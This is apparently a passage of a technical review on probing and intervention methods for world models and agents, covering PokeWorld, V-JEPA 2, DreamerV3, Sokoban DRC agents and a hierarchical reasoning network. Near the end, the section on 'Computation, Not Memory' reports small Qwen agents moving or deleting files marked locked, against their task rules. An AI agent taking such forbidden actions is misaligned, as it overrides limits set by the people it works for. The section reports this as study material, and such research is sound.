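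Tan and colleagues then trained several JEPA world models with the same data, architecture and amount of compute. The models differed in which sensors they received and which they had to predict. The table gives the $R^2$ of a linear probe on each model's predictor state, again on windows with contact. "Finger" stands for the finger's position and velocity.

| Inputs | Prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
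|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Embeddings | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, touch, finger | Embeddings | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Embeddings, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, touch, finger | Embeddings, touch, finger | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Recovery reference with all sensors | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Predicting touch made stiffness readable, but only receiving touch as input did not. The $R^2$ for stiffness also rose with the weight that the touch loss gave to moments of contact. In single training runs, it was 0.00 when the loss ignored those moments, 0.10 and 0.31 at low weights, and 0.49 at the usual weight.

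The training loss explains this. With squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible targets given the model's state. Information about a parameter lowers the loss only if it changes that average. Stiffness barely changes future images, so encoding it does almost nothing to lower the loss of a model that predicts only their embeddings.

The model that predicted touch from images alone scored 0.43, although the recovery reference for images scored −0.03. The model could score higher because its input contained more information. It received whole frames, which show the finger and how deeply it presses into the object, while the GRU for images received only the object's path.

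Nonlinear probes gave the same result for stiffness, with an $R^2$ of 0.00 when touch was only an input and 0.50 when it was also a target. That first score is weak evidence that the model lacks information about stiffness, because the nonlinear probe also scored 0.00 for mass on the same model, where the linear probe reached 0.21.

The same reasoning explains why the prediction horizon matters for velocity. A PokeWorld object moving at 0.5 units per second covers about a quarter of its radius in one step, but more than four times its radius in 16 steps if nothing slows it down. In one set of image-only models, the $R^2$ for velocity was 0.30 with a single next-step prediction and 0.64 with predictions 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. With three next-step predictions of the same total weight, it was 0.39, so the extra weight doesn't explain most of the gain.

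*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves a stricter limit for JEPAs that predict the next frame's embedding from only the current frame's embedding and the action. In these models, a target computed from a single frame can't identify velocity. PokeWorld's predictor receives a history of frames, which probably explains why some velocity was readable even with next-step targets.

Tan and colleagues repeated the input-and-target comparison on recordings of a real robot arm. A linear probe on an untrained network that received force readings recovered the current force with an $R^2$ of 0.91 on unfamiliar tasks. The score was −0.16 after training to predict only embeddings, and 0.88 after training to predict force as well. For current force, then, the force target mostly preserved information that training would otherwise have made unreadable to the probe. For force 0.4 seconds in the future, training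 raised the score from 0.38 to 0.47, about the same as a GRU on the raw sensor history.

### Forecasts that follow drag, and forecasts that don't

A linear probe can miss a parameter that a model's forecasts depend on. To test for this, Tan and colleagues measured how strongly a parameter affects a forecast $\hat y$, such as the distance an object will travel, and how strongly it affects the true outcome $y$. They fitted a regression to each, controlling for the object's current state and the other parameters, and divided one slope by the other:

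$$S = \frac{\beta_{\hat y \mid \theta}}{\beta_{y \mid \theta}}.$$

If one more unit of drag shortens the true glide by 10 centimeters and the forecast glide by 5, the slope ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the forecast changes with the parameter as much as the true outcome does, and 0 means the forecast doesn't change with it at all. Forecasts with a ratio of 1 can still be inaccurate, for example if they are all too short by the same amount.

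The drag probe on the PokeWorld model with all inputs and all targets scored only 0.12 on contact windows. It scored much higher on pure glides, but still well below the reference of 0.99. Yet the model's glide forecasts had a slope ratio of 1.04, almost exactly right, though they were too short on average.

A likely explanation is that the model encodes how far the object will travel, not its drag. Over a time $T$, a gliding object covers

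$$\frac{|\mathbf v(0)|\,(1 - e^{-\gamma T})}{\gamma}.$$

During the 0.8-second forecast, an object in PokeWorld travels 0.66 times its initial speed at the lowest drag and 0.24 times at the highest. An object with the highest drag and a speed of 1 therefore travels as far as one with the lowest drag and a speed of 0.36. The model's forecast is a linear function of the predictor state plus a term for the actions, so the state has to contain the distance the object will travel in a linear form. Recovering the drag would require dividing that distance by the speed, which a linear probe can't do.

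The correct dependence on drag disappeared in another test, where the model was shown the finger pushing an object and had to forecast the object's motion after the finger let go. The slope ratio for drag was about −0.03. The model predicted glides well after being shown the object slowing down, but there is no sign that it inferred drag from the push and could apply it afterwards.

The opposite case is the model mentioned earlier, from which a linear probe could read drag almost perfectly on pure glides although it forecast longer glides for objects with more drag. Tan and colleagues had given this model extra prediction targets that depend linearly on the hidden parameters. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of speed over four steps of length $\Delta t$:

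$$\log|\mathbf v_{t+4}| - \log|\mathbf v_t| = -4\gamma\,\Delta t.$$

The extra targets forced the state to encode drag in a readable form, but the separate part of the network that forecasts embeddings did not have to use that information correctly.

This model also received the object's position and velocity as inputs and had a more flexible forecasting head than the model with the ratio of 1.04, so the two differ in more than their targets. A fairer baseline had the same inputs and head but no extra targets. Compared with that baseline, when the finger let go of the object, the extra targets raised the drag probe's score from 0.06 to 0.41 but raised the slope ratio only from 0.07 to 0.12. A version that received the true parameters reached 0.55.

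For mass, Tan and colleagues compared the forecast effects of pushing a resting object with those of applying no force. The extra targets raised the probe's score from 0.10 to 0.48 and the slope ratio from 0.05 to 0.23. The forecasts did not become more accurate. Their error went from 0.68 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the score for predicting no effect.

Forecast error can also hide differences between models. Tan and colleagues froze both models and trained new heads directly on the effect of a push. Both heads had an error of 0.19, but the slope ratio for mass was 0.60 with the model trained on extra targets and 0.06 with the baseline. The baseline's forecasts were as accurate even though they barely depended on mass, probably because the positions of the finger and the object account for most of the differences between pushes.

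### Hidden objects in V-JEPA 2

Unlike PokeWorld, which hides an object's properties, *Tracking Is Not Permanence* hides the object itself. It studies V-JEPA 2, which is a passive video predictor and not an agent.

The study started with filmed magic tricks. V-JEPA 2's prediction error on these videos followed the amount of motion, not the moments that viewers found surprising. This result doesn't show whether the model lacked the right expectation or had it but the error failed to reflect it.

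For tricks with hands, the encoder may also have stopped representing the object. The researchers digitally added coins to videos of real hands and trained a linear probe to detect them. The probe was 75 to 89 per cent accurate while the palm was open, but 56 to 59 per cent accurate after the hand closed.

To read the model's prediction more directly, the researchers rendered simple scenes with two possible futures. A ball moves across the image, then either continues or vanishes. The two videos are identical up to that moment and then differ only in a strip along the ball's path. The predictor received the video without this strip and filled in the missing representation. The researchers then checked whether the prediction was closer to the encoder's representation of the strip with the ball or without it.

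The predictor receives the same input in both cases, so only information from before the ball was hidden can favor the world with the ball. This comparison also excludes errors elsewhere in the image, as Xu and Cai's local score does. To control for bias, the researchers repeat the test on videos in which no ball ever appears.

ViT-H, the model size that scored best on IntPhys, chose the ball in 92 per cent of 60 scenes immediately after it was hidden and in none of them 0.27 seconds later. The control scored 30 per cent and 0 at the same two times. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the model chose it in 41 per cent of scenes on average from about half a second onwards. Copying the last visible representation of that ball would have scored 97 to 98 per cent.

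In a harder version, a box closes over the ball and later opens. These are the results of several readouts on ViT-H. All but the first concern the moment when a moving box opens after 0.53 seconds.

| Readout | Result with the ball in the box | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the encoder, box still closed | 91–100% accuracy | – |
| Two-world comparison | Closer to the ball in 5% of scenes | 0% |
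| Encoder's probe applied to the predictor's output | Ball detected in 2% of scenes | 0% |
| New linear probe trained on the predictor's output | Distinguishes the two cases with 100% accuracy | – |
| Position between "absent" (0) and "present" (1) | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so its representation of the closed box can draw directly on the earlier frames that show the ball. The encoder's result is therefore not evidence of memory in the usual sense, but it does show that the information was available to the predictor.

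The 2 per cent figure alone could have reflected a mismatch between the probe and the predictor's output, which also affects decoders on imagined states. The new probe partly addresses this. It could detect that a ball had gone into the box, even when the comparison was with cases where the ball had left the picture as the box closed. But a probe can do this using any lasting difference in the output, so the result doesn't show that the predictor represented a ball in the opened box. Together, the two probes suggest that the output depends on what happened earlier but lacks the feature that the encoder uses for a visible ball.

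The last row of the table measures the trace that remains. Let $\hat z$ be the predicted representation of the region, and $z_1$ and $z_0$ the encoder's representations with and without the ball. The position between the two is

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \hat z - z_0,\; z_1 - z_0\rangle}{\lVert z_1 - z_0\rVert^2}.$$

For the moving ball without a box, $\alpha$ was 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 in the control and 0.87 for a copy of the last visible representation. After subtracting the control value, the prediction retained about 40 per cent of the signal that copying would have preserved. In the closed box, this share was 41 per cent after 0.53 seconds and 14 per cent after 2.93 seconds. The signal was weak but too consistent to be due to chance.

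A yes-or-no comparison hides this because it counts any prediction closer to "absent" than to "present" as a complete loss. With the moving ball, a small shift in the prediction lowered the score from 92 per cent to 0. By this measure the model no longer predicts the ball, but it still has some information about it.

The result also depends on how the researchers query the predictor. In training, V-JEPA 2 fills in regions that are missing from every frame, with about 90 per cent of the video hidden. Under conditions similar to training, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two model sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. When most of the image is visible, the predictor may fill the gap from the surrounding background instead of from earlier frames, although the study doesn't establish this as the cause.

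The choice of control mattered just as much in tests of Cosmos, a model that predicts video as a sequence of tokens. The tests measured how much more probability Cosmos assigned to a ball than to an empty box when a moving box opened. This evidence for the ball was 20.1 nats higher than in scenes where no ball had gone into the box, but 2.7 nats lower than in scenes where a ball had left the picture. Cosmos apparently predicted a ball somewhere in the scene rather than specifically in the box, although the first comparison alone would look like memory. When the box was stationary, the evidence was 20.7 nats higher than in scenes where a ball had left the picture.

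Other video models also contain information that may not appear in their output. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on the internal states of three video diffusion models distinguished plausible from implausible clips at least as well as probes on dedicated video encoders.

### Why the benchmark score did not track the belief

V-JEPA 2 correctly identified the impossible video in 84.2 per cent of IntPhys pairs, although it usually stopped predicting a hidden moving ball within a fraction of a second. Garrido and colleagues reported 98 per cent for the original V-JEPA on the same benchmark, using a different scoring rule.

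One way to test whether IntPhys measures belief in hidden objects is to change that belief and see whether the score changes too. The researchers trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes in which a ball goes into a box. Afterwards, the model chose the ball in every test scene when the box opened, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3 per cent. This rise does not confirm that the benchmark measures the belief, because three other training sets also raised the score without teaching the model that the ball stays in the box.

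| Training scenes | Hidden moving ball chosen after 1.07 s | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 3% | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| Moving objects | 88% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Motionless objects | 18% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 58% | 88.7% | 91.0% |

With two context frames, the model trained on motionless objects scored almost as high on the benchmark as the one trained on moving objects, and higher than the one trained on jumping objects. It was worse than both at keeping a moving ball, and much worse than the model trained on moving objects. All three did about equally well on a hidden stationary ball.

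A model trained on jumping objects may have lower prediction error on jumps, which could explain the benchmark result. Many impossible IntPhys videos show objects appearing, disappearing or jumping, so lower error on these events would reduce the score regardless of how well the model represents hidden objects. The short context could also contribute. Two frames cover only about a quarter of a second, so a prediction that starts after an object has gone behind a screen can't use the earlier frames that showed it.

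The last column uses the lowest error over several context lengths, as Garrido and colleagues did. With this rule, motionless objects no longer had an advantage over jumping ones. The researchers' version of the rule did not reproduce the published V-JEPA scores, so this comparison applies only to their own models.

The results disagreed most clearly when the model was trained on real hands. On the few held-out clips from one dataset, the model predicted a coin in all eight clips where it had been left in the hand and in none of the three where it had been removed earlier. But its IntPhys score fell to 27 and 31 per cent in two training runs, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

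These experiments show that an IntPhys score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to whether a model keeps predicting a hidden object. The high score that Garrido and colleagues reported is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief in hidden objects. The experiments don't show that the models learned object permanence in general. The box training used the same simple graphics as the test, and the model chose the ball in 85 to 97 per cent of scenes with backgrounds from natural video.

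### Accumulated error in a small DreamerV3

*Reading the Room* tests whether a small DreamerV3's recurrent state reflects confusion, the paper's term for a recent series of errors by the model. The other two studies examine what a model represents about objects. This DreamerV3 has about 12 million parameters and learned CartPole, a reaching task and a pendulum task from short lists of numbers instead of images.

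Before the observation at step $t$ arrives, a logistic probe on $h_t$ predicts whether the KL divergence at that step will be above the median. The study compares the probe with disagreement among five separately trained models and with reconstruction error. On ordinary CartPole states, the probe and the disagreement performed almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.868.

One test separated reconstruction error from KL divergence by comparing states with similar KL divergence. It combined 10,000 ordinary states with versions of the same states with noisy observations, then sorted them all into ten groups by KL divergence. Within each group, it compared the 30 per cent of states with the highest reconstruction error with the 30 per cent with the lowest. The two sets had nearly the same average KL divergence, 23.9 and 22.9 nats, but their reconstruction errors differed by a factor of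 nine. Another test measured how well each signal detects unfamiliar inputs.

| Signal | AUROC on the matched test | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on $h_t$ | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Disagreement among five models | 0.55 | 0.966 |
| Reconstruction error | – (defines the two sets) | 0.996 |

The probe was useful on the matched test but no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs, whereas disagreement was useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs but close to chance on the matched test. The study's abstract describes disagreement as below chance on the matched test, but its score of 0.55 is slightly above chance. Disagreement scored 0.561 with two models and 0.550 with five, so adding models didn't help.

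To find out what the probe reads, the study compares its output with a discounted count of recent steps with high KL divergence:

$$C_t = \sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i\, \mathbf 1\bigl[\mathrm{KL}_{t-i} > \text{median}\bigr], \qquad \gamma = 0.95.$$

A step's weight in this count halves after about 13 steps. On CartPole, the count explained 80 per cent of the variance in the probe's output, compared with 52 per cent for the current KL divergence alone. The probe's output therefore follows the recent history of errors more closely than the latest error.

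This doesn't prove that the model keeps a count of its errors, because some situations, such as a fast swing of the pole, are hard to predict for many steps in a row. A state that encoded only the swing would also predict high KL divergence and correlate with the count. Comparing the probe with one trained on the cart and pole's true state would help test this explanation. The entropy of the prior would be another useful comparison, because it also depends on $h_t$ and measures how uncertain the model is about the next observation.

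### The reversed result on the pendulum

On the pendulum task, the discounted count explained 86 per cent of the variance in the probe's output, even more than on CartPole. But the AUROC on the matched test averaged 0.40 over four training runs and was below 0.5 in all of them, meaning the probe tended to give higher scores to states the test labeled less confused.

The study traces this to the labels. The matched test uses high reconstruction error as a stand-in for confusion, which works only if the two are correlated among states with similar KL divergence. Within the matched groups, the correlation between reconstruction error and the discounted count was 0.39 on CartPole but −0.12 on the pendulum, so the pendulum states labeled as confused tended to have slightly lower counts. Labeling the pendulum states by the count itself raised the AUROC to 0.53, still close to chance.

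The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The study recommends checking the sign of this correlation before trusting such a test. But on the reaching task the correlation was also negative, at −0.09, and the probe still averaged 0.65, so the sign alone doesn't predict whether the result will reverse. The separation between confusion and novelty is well supported only on CartPole.

### Does the model use the signal?

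*Reading the Room* also claims that the model uses the confusion signal. The main experiment removes the probe's direction from the state and measures the effect on the probe's score. If $v$ is the unit vector along the probe's weights $w$, the edited state is $h' = h - (h \cdot v)v$, and

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (h \cdot v)(w \cdot v) = 0.$$

The edit removes everything the probe reads, so the score has to change whether or not any other part of the model uses this direction. The immediate drop of 0.586 is therefore not evidence that the model uses it. The study compares the drop with the effect of removing 50 random directions, but a random direction in a 256-dimensional space typically has about a sixteenth of its length along $v$, so none of them is likely to change the score as much.

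Another experiment replaces the state's component along $v$ with the value from a real state at the opposite end of the scale. This avoids an artificial value but still directly changes the number that the probe reads, so the resulting drop of 0.761 has the same problem.

Effects at later steps are more informative, because the model's own dynamics could have erased the edit. Of the original effect, 81 per cent remained after one step, 60 per cent after five and 50 per cent after ten, so the recurrent state preserves some of this information for at least ten steps. But a GRU carries much of its state forward by design, so some persistence is expected. The measurement also uses only the probe's score, so it doesn't show that the information affects the model's predictions.

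The study also reports a behavioral effect on "routing", the decision whether to check a real observation or continue with an imagined one. Removing the direction changed 82 per cent of these decisions, compared with 25 per cent for random directions. However, the researcher, not the agent, makes these decisions by applying a threshold to the probe's score, so the result largely follows from the same arithmetic. Even so, the effect stood out in only three of five separately trained models.

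The edit did not change how far an imagined rollout drifted from the real episode, or how well the decoder reconstructed the next observation, any more than random edits did. Neither measurement depended on the probe. The edit also had no clear effect on next-step prediction error in any of the five models. The experiments support the conclusion that recent error can be decoded from $h_t$ and persists there, but not that the model uses it.

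A signal can be useful to a researcher even if the model doesn't use it. Berger and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement can stay low while the error of a Dreamer-type rollout grows. On CartPole, the confusion score correlated moderately with the drift between imagined and real states (0.39) and with the overestimation of reward (0.48). Giving less weight to rollouts with high scores made the value estimates worse.

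The study also compared the probe with a simpler signal, the KL divergence from the previous step. It used each to choose 30 per cent of steps for checking, then measured what share of the most surprising quarter of steps had been chosen. Random selection would include 30 per cent of them.

| Task | Probe on $h_t$ | Previous step's KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Reaching | 53.9% | 26.7% |
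| Pendulum | 72.9% | 76.0% |

The probe had a clear advantage only on the reaching task. On the other two tasks, methods that don't require training a probe did as well or slightly better.

### Results by readout

The table brings together the main results from the three models. A dash means that the study has no comparable measurement.

| Readout | PokeWorld | V-JEPA 2 with hidden objects | Small DreamerV3 on CartPole |
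|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Stiffness: −0.01 with touch as an input only, 0.50 with touch also as a target. Drag: 0.12 on contact windows | Encoder: visible ball found with 100% accuracy. Predictor: ball in the box found in 2% of scenes | 0.72 on the matched test, 0.49 for unfamiliar inputs |
| Nonlinear probe | Stiffness: 0.00 with touch as an input only, 0.50 with touch also as a target | – | – |
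| Prediction or reconstruction error | Same error of 0.19 for push forecasts with and without a strong dependence on mass | Followed motion in magic tricks; 84.2% on IntPhys | 0.996 for unfamiliar inputs |
| Forecast or filled-in prediction | Correct dependence on drag after a glide (1.04), none after a push (−0.03) | Moving ball chosen in 92% of scenes at first and 0% after 0.27 s, with a weak trace remaining | Rollout drift unchanged after removal of the probe's direction |
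| Disagreement among models | – | – | 0.55 on the matched test, 0.966 for unfamiliar inputs |

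## Interventions that test whether the agent uses what a readout finds

A readout can be accurate even if the agent doesn't use what the readout finds. The agent's policy may not depend on the direction in the state that a probe reads, or on the forecasts that prediction error and rollouts test. A Dreamer-type actor, for example, may use a different part of the state.

An intervention can separate possible causes that always occur together, which more recordings can't do. Suppose an agent turns left in every room with a red floor, and the door in those rooms is always on the left. Probes detect both the floor color and the door's position, and both predict the turn perfectly. To test whether the agent uses the floor color, the researcher changes only the part of the state that encodes it, lets the agent continue, and checks whether it still turns left.

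### Edits and controls

Let $m$ be the agent's state, $v$ a vector of length 1 along the probe's weights, and $m^A$ a real state from another episode. Most interventions use one of these edits:

| Edit | New state | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | $m + \alpha v$ | Pushes it toward one answer with strength $\alpha$ |
| Removal | $m - (v \cdot m)\,v$ | Deletes everything the probe reads |
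| Swap along a direction | $m + (v \cdot m^A - v \cdot m)\,v$ | Copies the probe's reading from the other state |
| Swap of a component | One part of $m$ replaced by the same part of $m^A$ | Copies everything that part contains |

The researcher then measures the agent's action or the model's forecast. The probe's score can't show whether the agent uses the information, because the edit changes that score by construction, as happened with the small DreamerV3.

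Almost any large disturbance changes behavior, so the natural measure is a difference:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{target action} \mid \text{edit along } v) - P(\text{target action} \mid \text{edit along } u),$$

where $u$ is a random direction and both edits have the same size. Without that comparison, the edits to IRIS were weak evidence. The target also has to be specific. The Othello-GPT edits were convincing because the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

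Editing along a random direction is a fairly weak control, because a random direction barely overlaps with the few directions that the network may use. Editing along the direction of a probe for some other quantity is a stronger control.

### The first Sokoban tests

The most detailed tests of this kind on an agent use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose memory is a grid that matches the board. Its three layers update three times before each action, in steps called ticks. It learned from reward alone and never predicts an observation. Guez and colleagues introduced the design in 2019 and found that it solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which suggested that it plans.

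Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, turned this suggestion into a testable definition. They call a plan causally represented if a simple probe can predict the agent's future actions from its state, and if editing the state changes those actions to match the probe's new prediction. Their edit is the smallest change that raises the probe's score $p \cdot h$ to a chosen level $\alpha$:

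$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

If the score is already high enough, the edit does nothing. For probes that choose among directions, the edit also sets the scores of the competing answers to zero.

For each of four linear probes, the table shows how well the probe predicted, measured by F1, and how often edits along its direction changed the action as intended. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects).

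| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will push | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether edits along it would work. The next-box probe predicted almost as well as the box-direction probe, but edits along it rarely worked. The best-case column is lenient because, for box directions, it counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without immediately trapping the box. The average is low partly because the agent tended to resist pushes that would trap a box.

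Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently was, so the rest of the state still encoded the old plan. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it instead.

### Plans decoded square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another DRC agent with similar probes. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe also has a "never" class. The labels come from what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

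The smaller version of each probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, and has 160 parameters. The larger version reads a 3 × 3 patch and has 1,440 parameters. Baseline probes receive the raw observation of the same squares. The table gives the best layer's F1, averaged over the five possible answers.

| Probe and input | Agent's approach | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square, agent's state | 0.86 | 0.93 |
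| One square, raw observation | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 × 3 patch, agent's state | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 × 3 patch, raw observation | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A linear probe that reads a single square can't search for a route across the board, so the network must have done most of the route-finding. Reading a wider patch helps the probe little, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. But the raw baseline is weak, because one raw square contains nothing about the rest of the board, while even an untrained recurrent network would mix in information from neighboring squares. Probes fitted at different stages of training partly make up for this weakness. Their scores rose mostly early in training, as the agent began to benefit from extra time.

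To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behavior more closely as the ticks passed. In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Longer routes also took more time. In levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor, the agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor, but it needed three to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor.

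Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent evaluates its plans and revises bad ones. Their evidence for evaluation comes mainly from examples, such as an agent that dropped a route after a wall appeared across it. In other examples, the agent failed to adopt a shorter route after a wall disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an estimate of each plan's value and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by comparing complete plans. Both studies conclude that the agent has a plan and that the plan improves with time.

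### Changing the agent's route

To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent takes without edits, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had to walk the long way and 200 in which it had to push a box the long way.

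| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the probe vectors and worked surprisingly often, probably because disturbing the squares on the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid them. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than the success rate. For box routes, this difference grows from 25 points in the first layer to 77 in the third. The random baseline is imprecise because it averages only five sets of vectors, whose success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 points.

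In another experiment, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels that the agent always failed without extra time, because it immediately pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it still needed. Adding the vectors for a better plan let it solve levels of this kind. This result is harder to explain by disruption, because breaking an agent's plan at random should rarely produce a correct solution. However, changing only the box's direction in the second layer did no better than random vectors.

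These results matter because probes are the only readouts that work on an agent with no prediction head. The probe decodes where boxes will go, which is something like a forecast, and the edit tests whether the agent acts on that forecast. The forecast is narrower than a rollout because it covers only the future the agent is heading for. A researcher can't use it to see what would follow from an arbitrary action sequence.

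A world model in the strict sense requires a rule for how the environment changes, so a decoded plan alone doesn't qualify. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of such a rule in the weights of a DRC agent. Individual channels of its memory represent moves in one direction, and the weights between them extend a route by the displacement each move produces. At obstacles, negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps. This could explain how the agent drops bad routes without estimating their value. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

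A weak effect from a probe's direction doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information. In the same study, editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe. For box movement, editing the channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases and using the probe worked in 82.5 per cent. The agent-movement probe had found real information, but its direction was poor for changing that information. The 53.2 per cent is probably an underestimate, because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was.

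### Two states with similar probe scores

A probe can also give similar scores to two parts of a network that have very different effects. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two states. The network isn't an agent, because it takes no actions. Its low-level state changes several times in each round of reasoning, and its high-level state changes less often. The answer comes from the high-level state.

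The maze experiments used linear probes trained to predict whether the network's answer contained a valid path. They also set each state to zero or replaced it with the corresponding state from a different maze. The last four rows show by how many percentage points these interventions reduced the share of valid paths.

| Test | High-level state | Low-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, last step | 95.7% | 92.1% |
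| Zeroed at the last step | 38.5 | At most 4.5 |
| Zeroed at any earlier tested step | Small | At most 4.5 |
| Swapped at step 4 of 0–15 | 0.8 | 43.2 |
| Swapped at the last step | 26 | 43 to 56 |

Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze midway through the computation did about 50 times as much damage as doing the same to the high-level state, although their probe scores differed by less than four points. Zeroing the states suggested almost the opposite. The results probably differ because the network can rebuild an empty low-level state from the high-level state and the maze, whereas a state from another maze contains a plausible but wrong path. The drop in valid paths shows that the swap did damage, but it doesn't show that the network drew the other maze's path. The Sudoku result is more specific, because swapping the high-level state shifted the answer toward the other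 puzzle's digits.

Rodrigues and Kang also removed the probes' directions and found that this had no more effect than removing random directions. They conclude that a network need not use the information a probe can decode. That is true in general, but these probes are a weak example because they scored about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Removing a direction that contains little information should have little effect. The network drew a valid path in about 92 per cent of mazes, so a probe that always answered "valid" would have scored about as well as the low-level probe. The probe for whether a Sudoku digit was correct scored 82.5 per cent, when about 82 per cent of the digits were correct.

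Random controls were more informative in another of their tests, which used a sparse autoencoder to represent each state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. In a version of the network trained with a different method, deleting the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 29.64 points, and deleting 50 random features lowered it by 29.63. Both drops may come mostly from replacing the state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which happens in either case. Passing the state through the autoencoder without deleting anything would test this.

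### Correct answers and unsafe actions

A language-model agent can describe its surroundings correctly and still act as if it didn't know them. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the task of archiving unlocked files without touching locked ones. The agent occasionally received a message that a file's lock had been switched. The message left out whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the earlier messages.

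Their readout asks the model whether file $f$ is locked and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s_f = \ln p(\text{locked}) - \ln p(\text{unlocked}).$$

The experiment varied what Qwen3-8B received before it chose a command, using 400 saved prompts. A violation is an attempt to move or delete a locked file.

| Before the command | AUROC of the state readout | Violations | Attempts to move or delete a file |
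|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.866 | 21 | 43 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 1.000 | 32 | 101 |
| The model's own written reasoning | 0.935 | 3 | 52 |

With the table, the readout was perfect and the share of unsafe attempts fell from 49 to 32 per cent, but the agent attempted far more moves, so the number of violations rose. When the agent reasoned for itself instead, the readout was less accurate but its actions were far safer. Losing track of switches doesn't explain all the failures. In ordinary runs without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files involved a file explicitly described as locked in the history and not switched since.

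Editing the written reasoning shows more directly that the readout can change while the action stays the same. Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When Qwen3-8B received the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and in none when it used its own reasoning. Changing only the statements about the lock shifted the readout but changed the move in just one pair. The action apparently followed the reasoning's conclusion about what to do rather than its description of the file.

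They also swapped internal activations between the two histories and measured how much of the difference in output this reproduced. For the state answer, the question's tokens accounted for most of the effect in the middle layers. For the action, swapping activations elsewhere in the history reproduced up to 57 per cent of the difference. One explanation is that the model assembles the lock's current value when asked for it, but not before it acts. If so, a correct answer to a question can be weak evidence about how the model decides.

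### Edited states that never occur

The main objection to interventions is that they can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edit do this. The change is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also produce the expected behavior by activating a hidden pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

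Researchers can limit the problem by keeping edits small. In Sokoban, very strong edits worked less often than moderate ones, which Bush and colleagues attribute to unnatural states. Swapping in a value from a real state avoids impossible values, but its combination with the rest of the state may still be new. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues instead removed a channel's memory by setting its previous value to zero, then letting the network recompute the channel from the current observation and the other channels. The solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent when they did this to 59 channels that store the plan, and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to 37 other channels. Using a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

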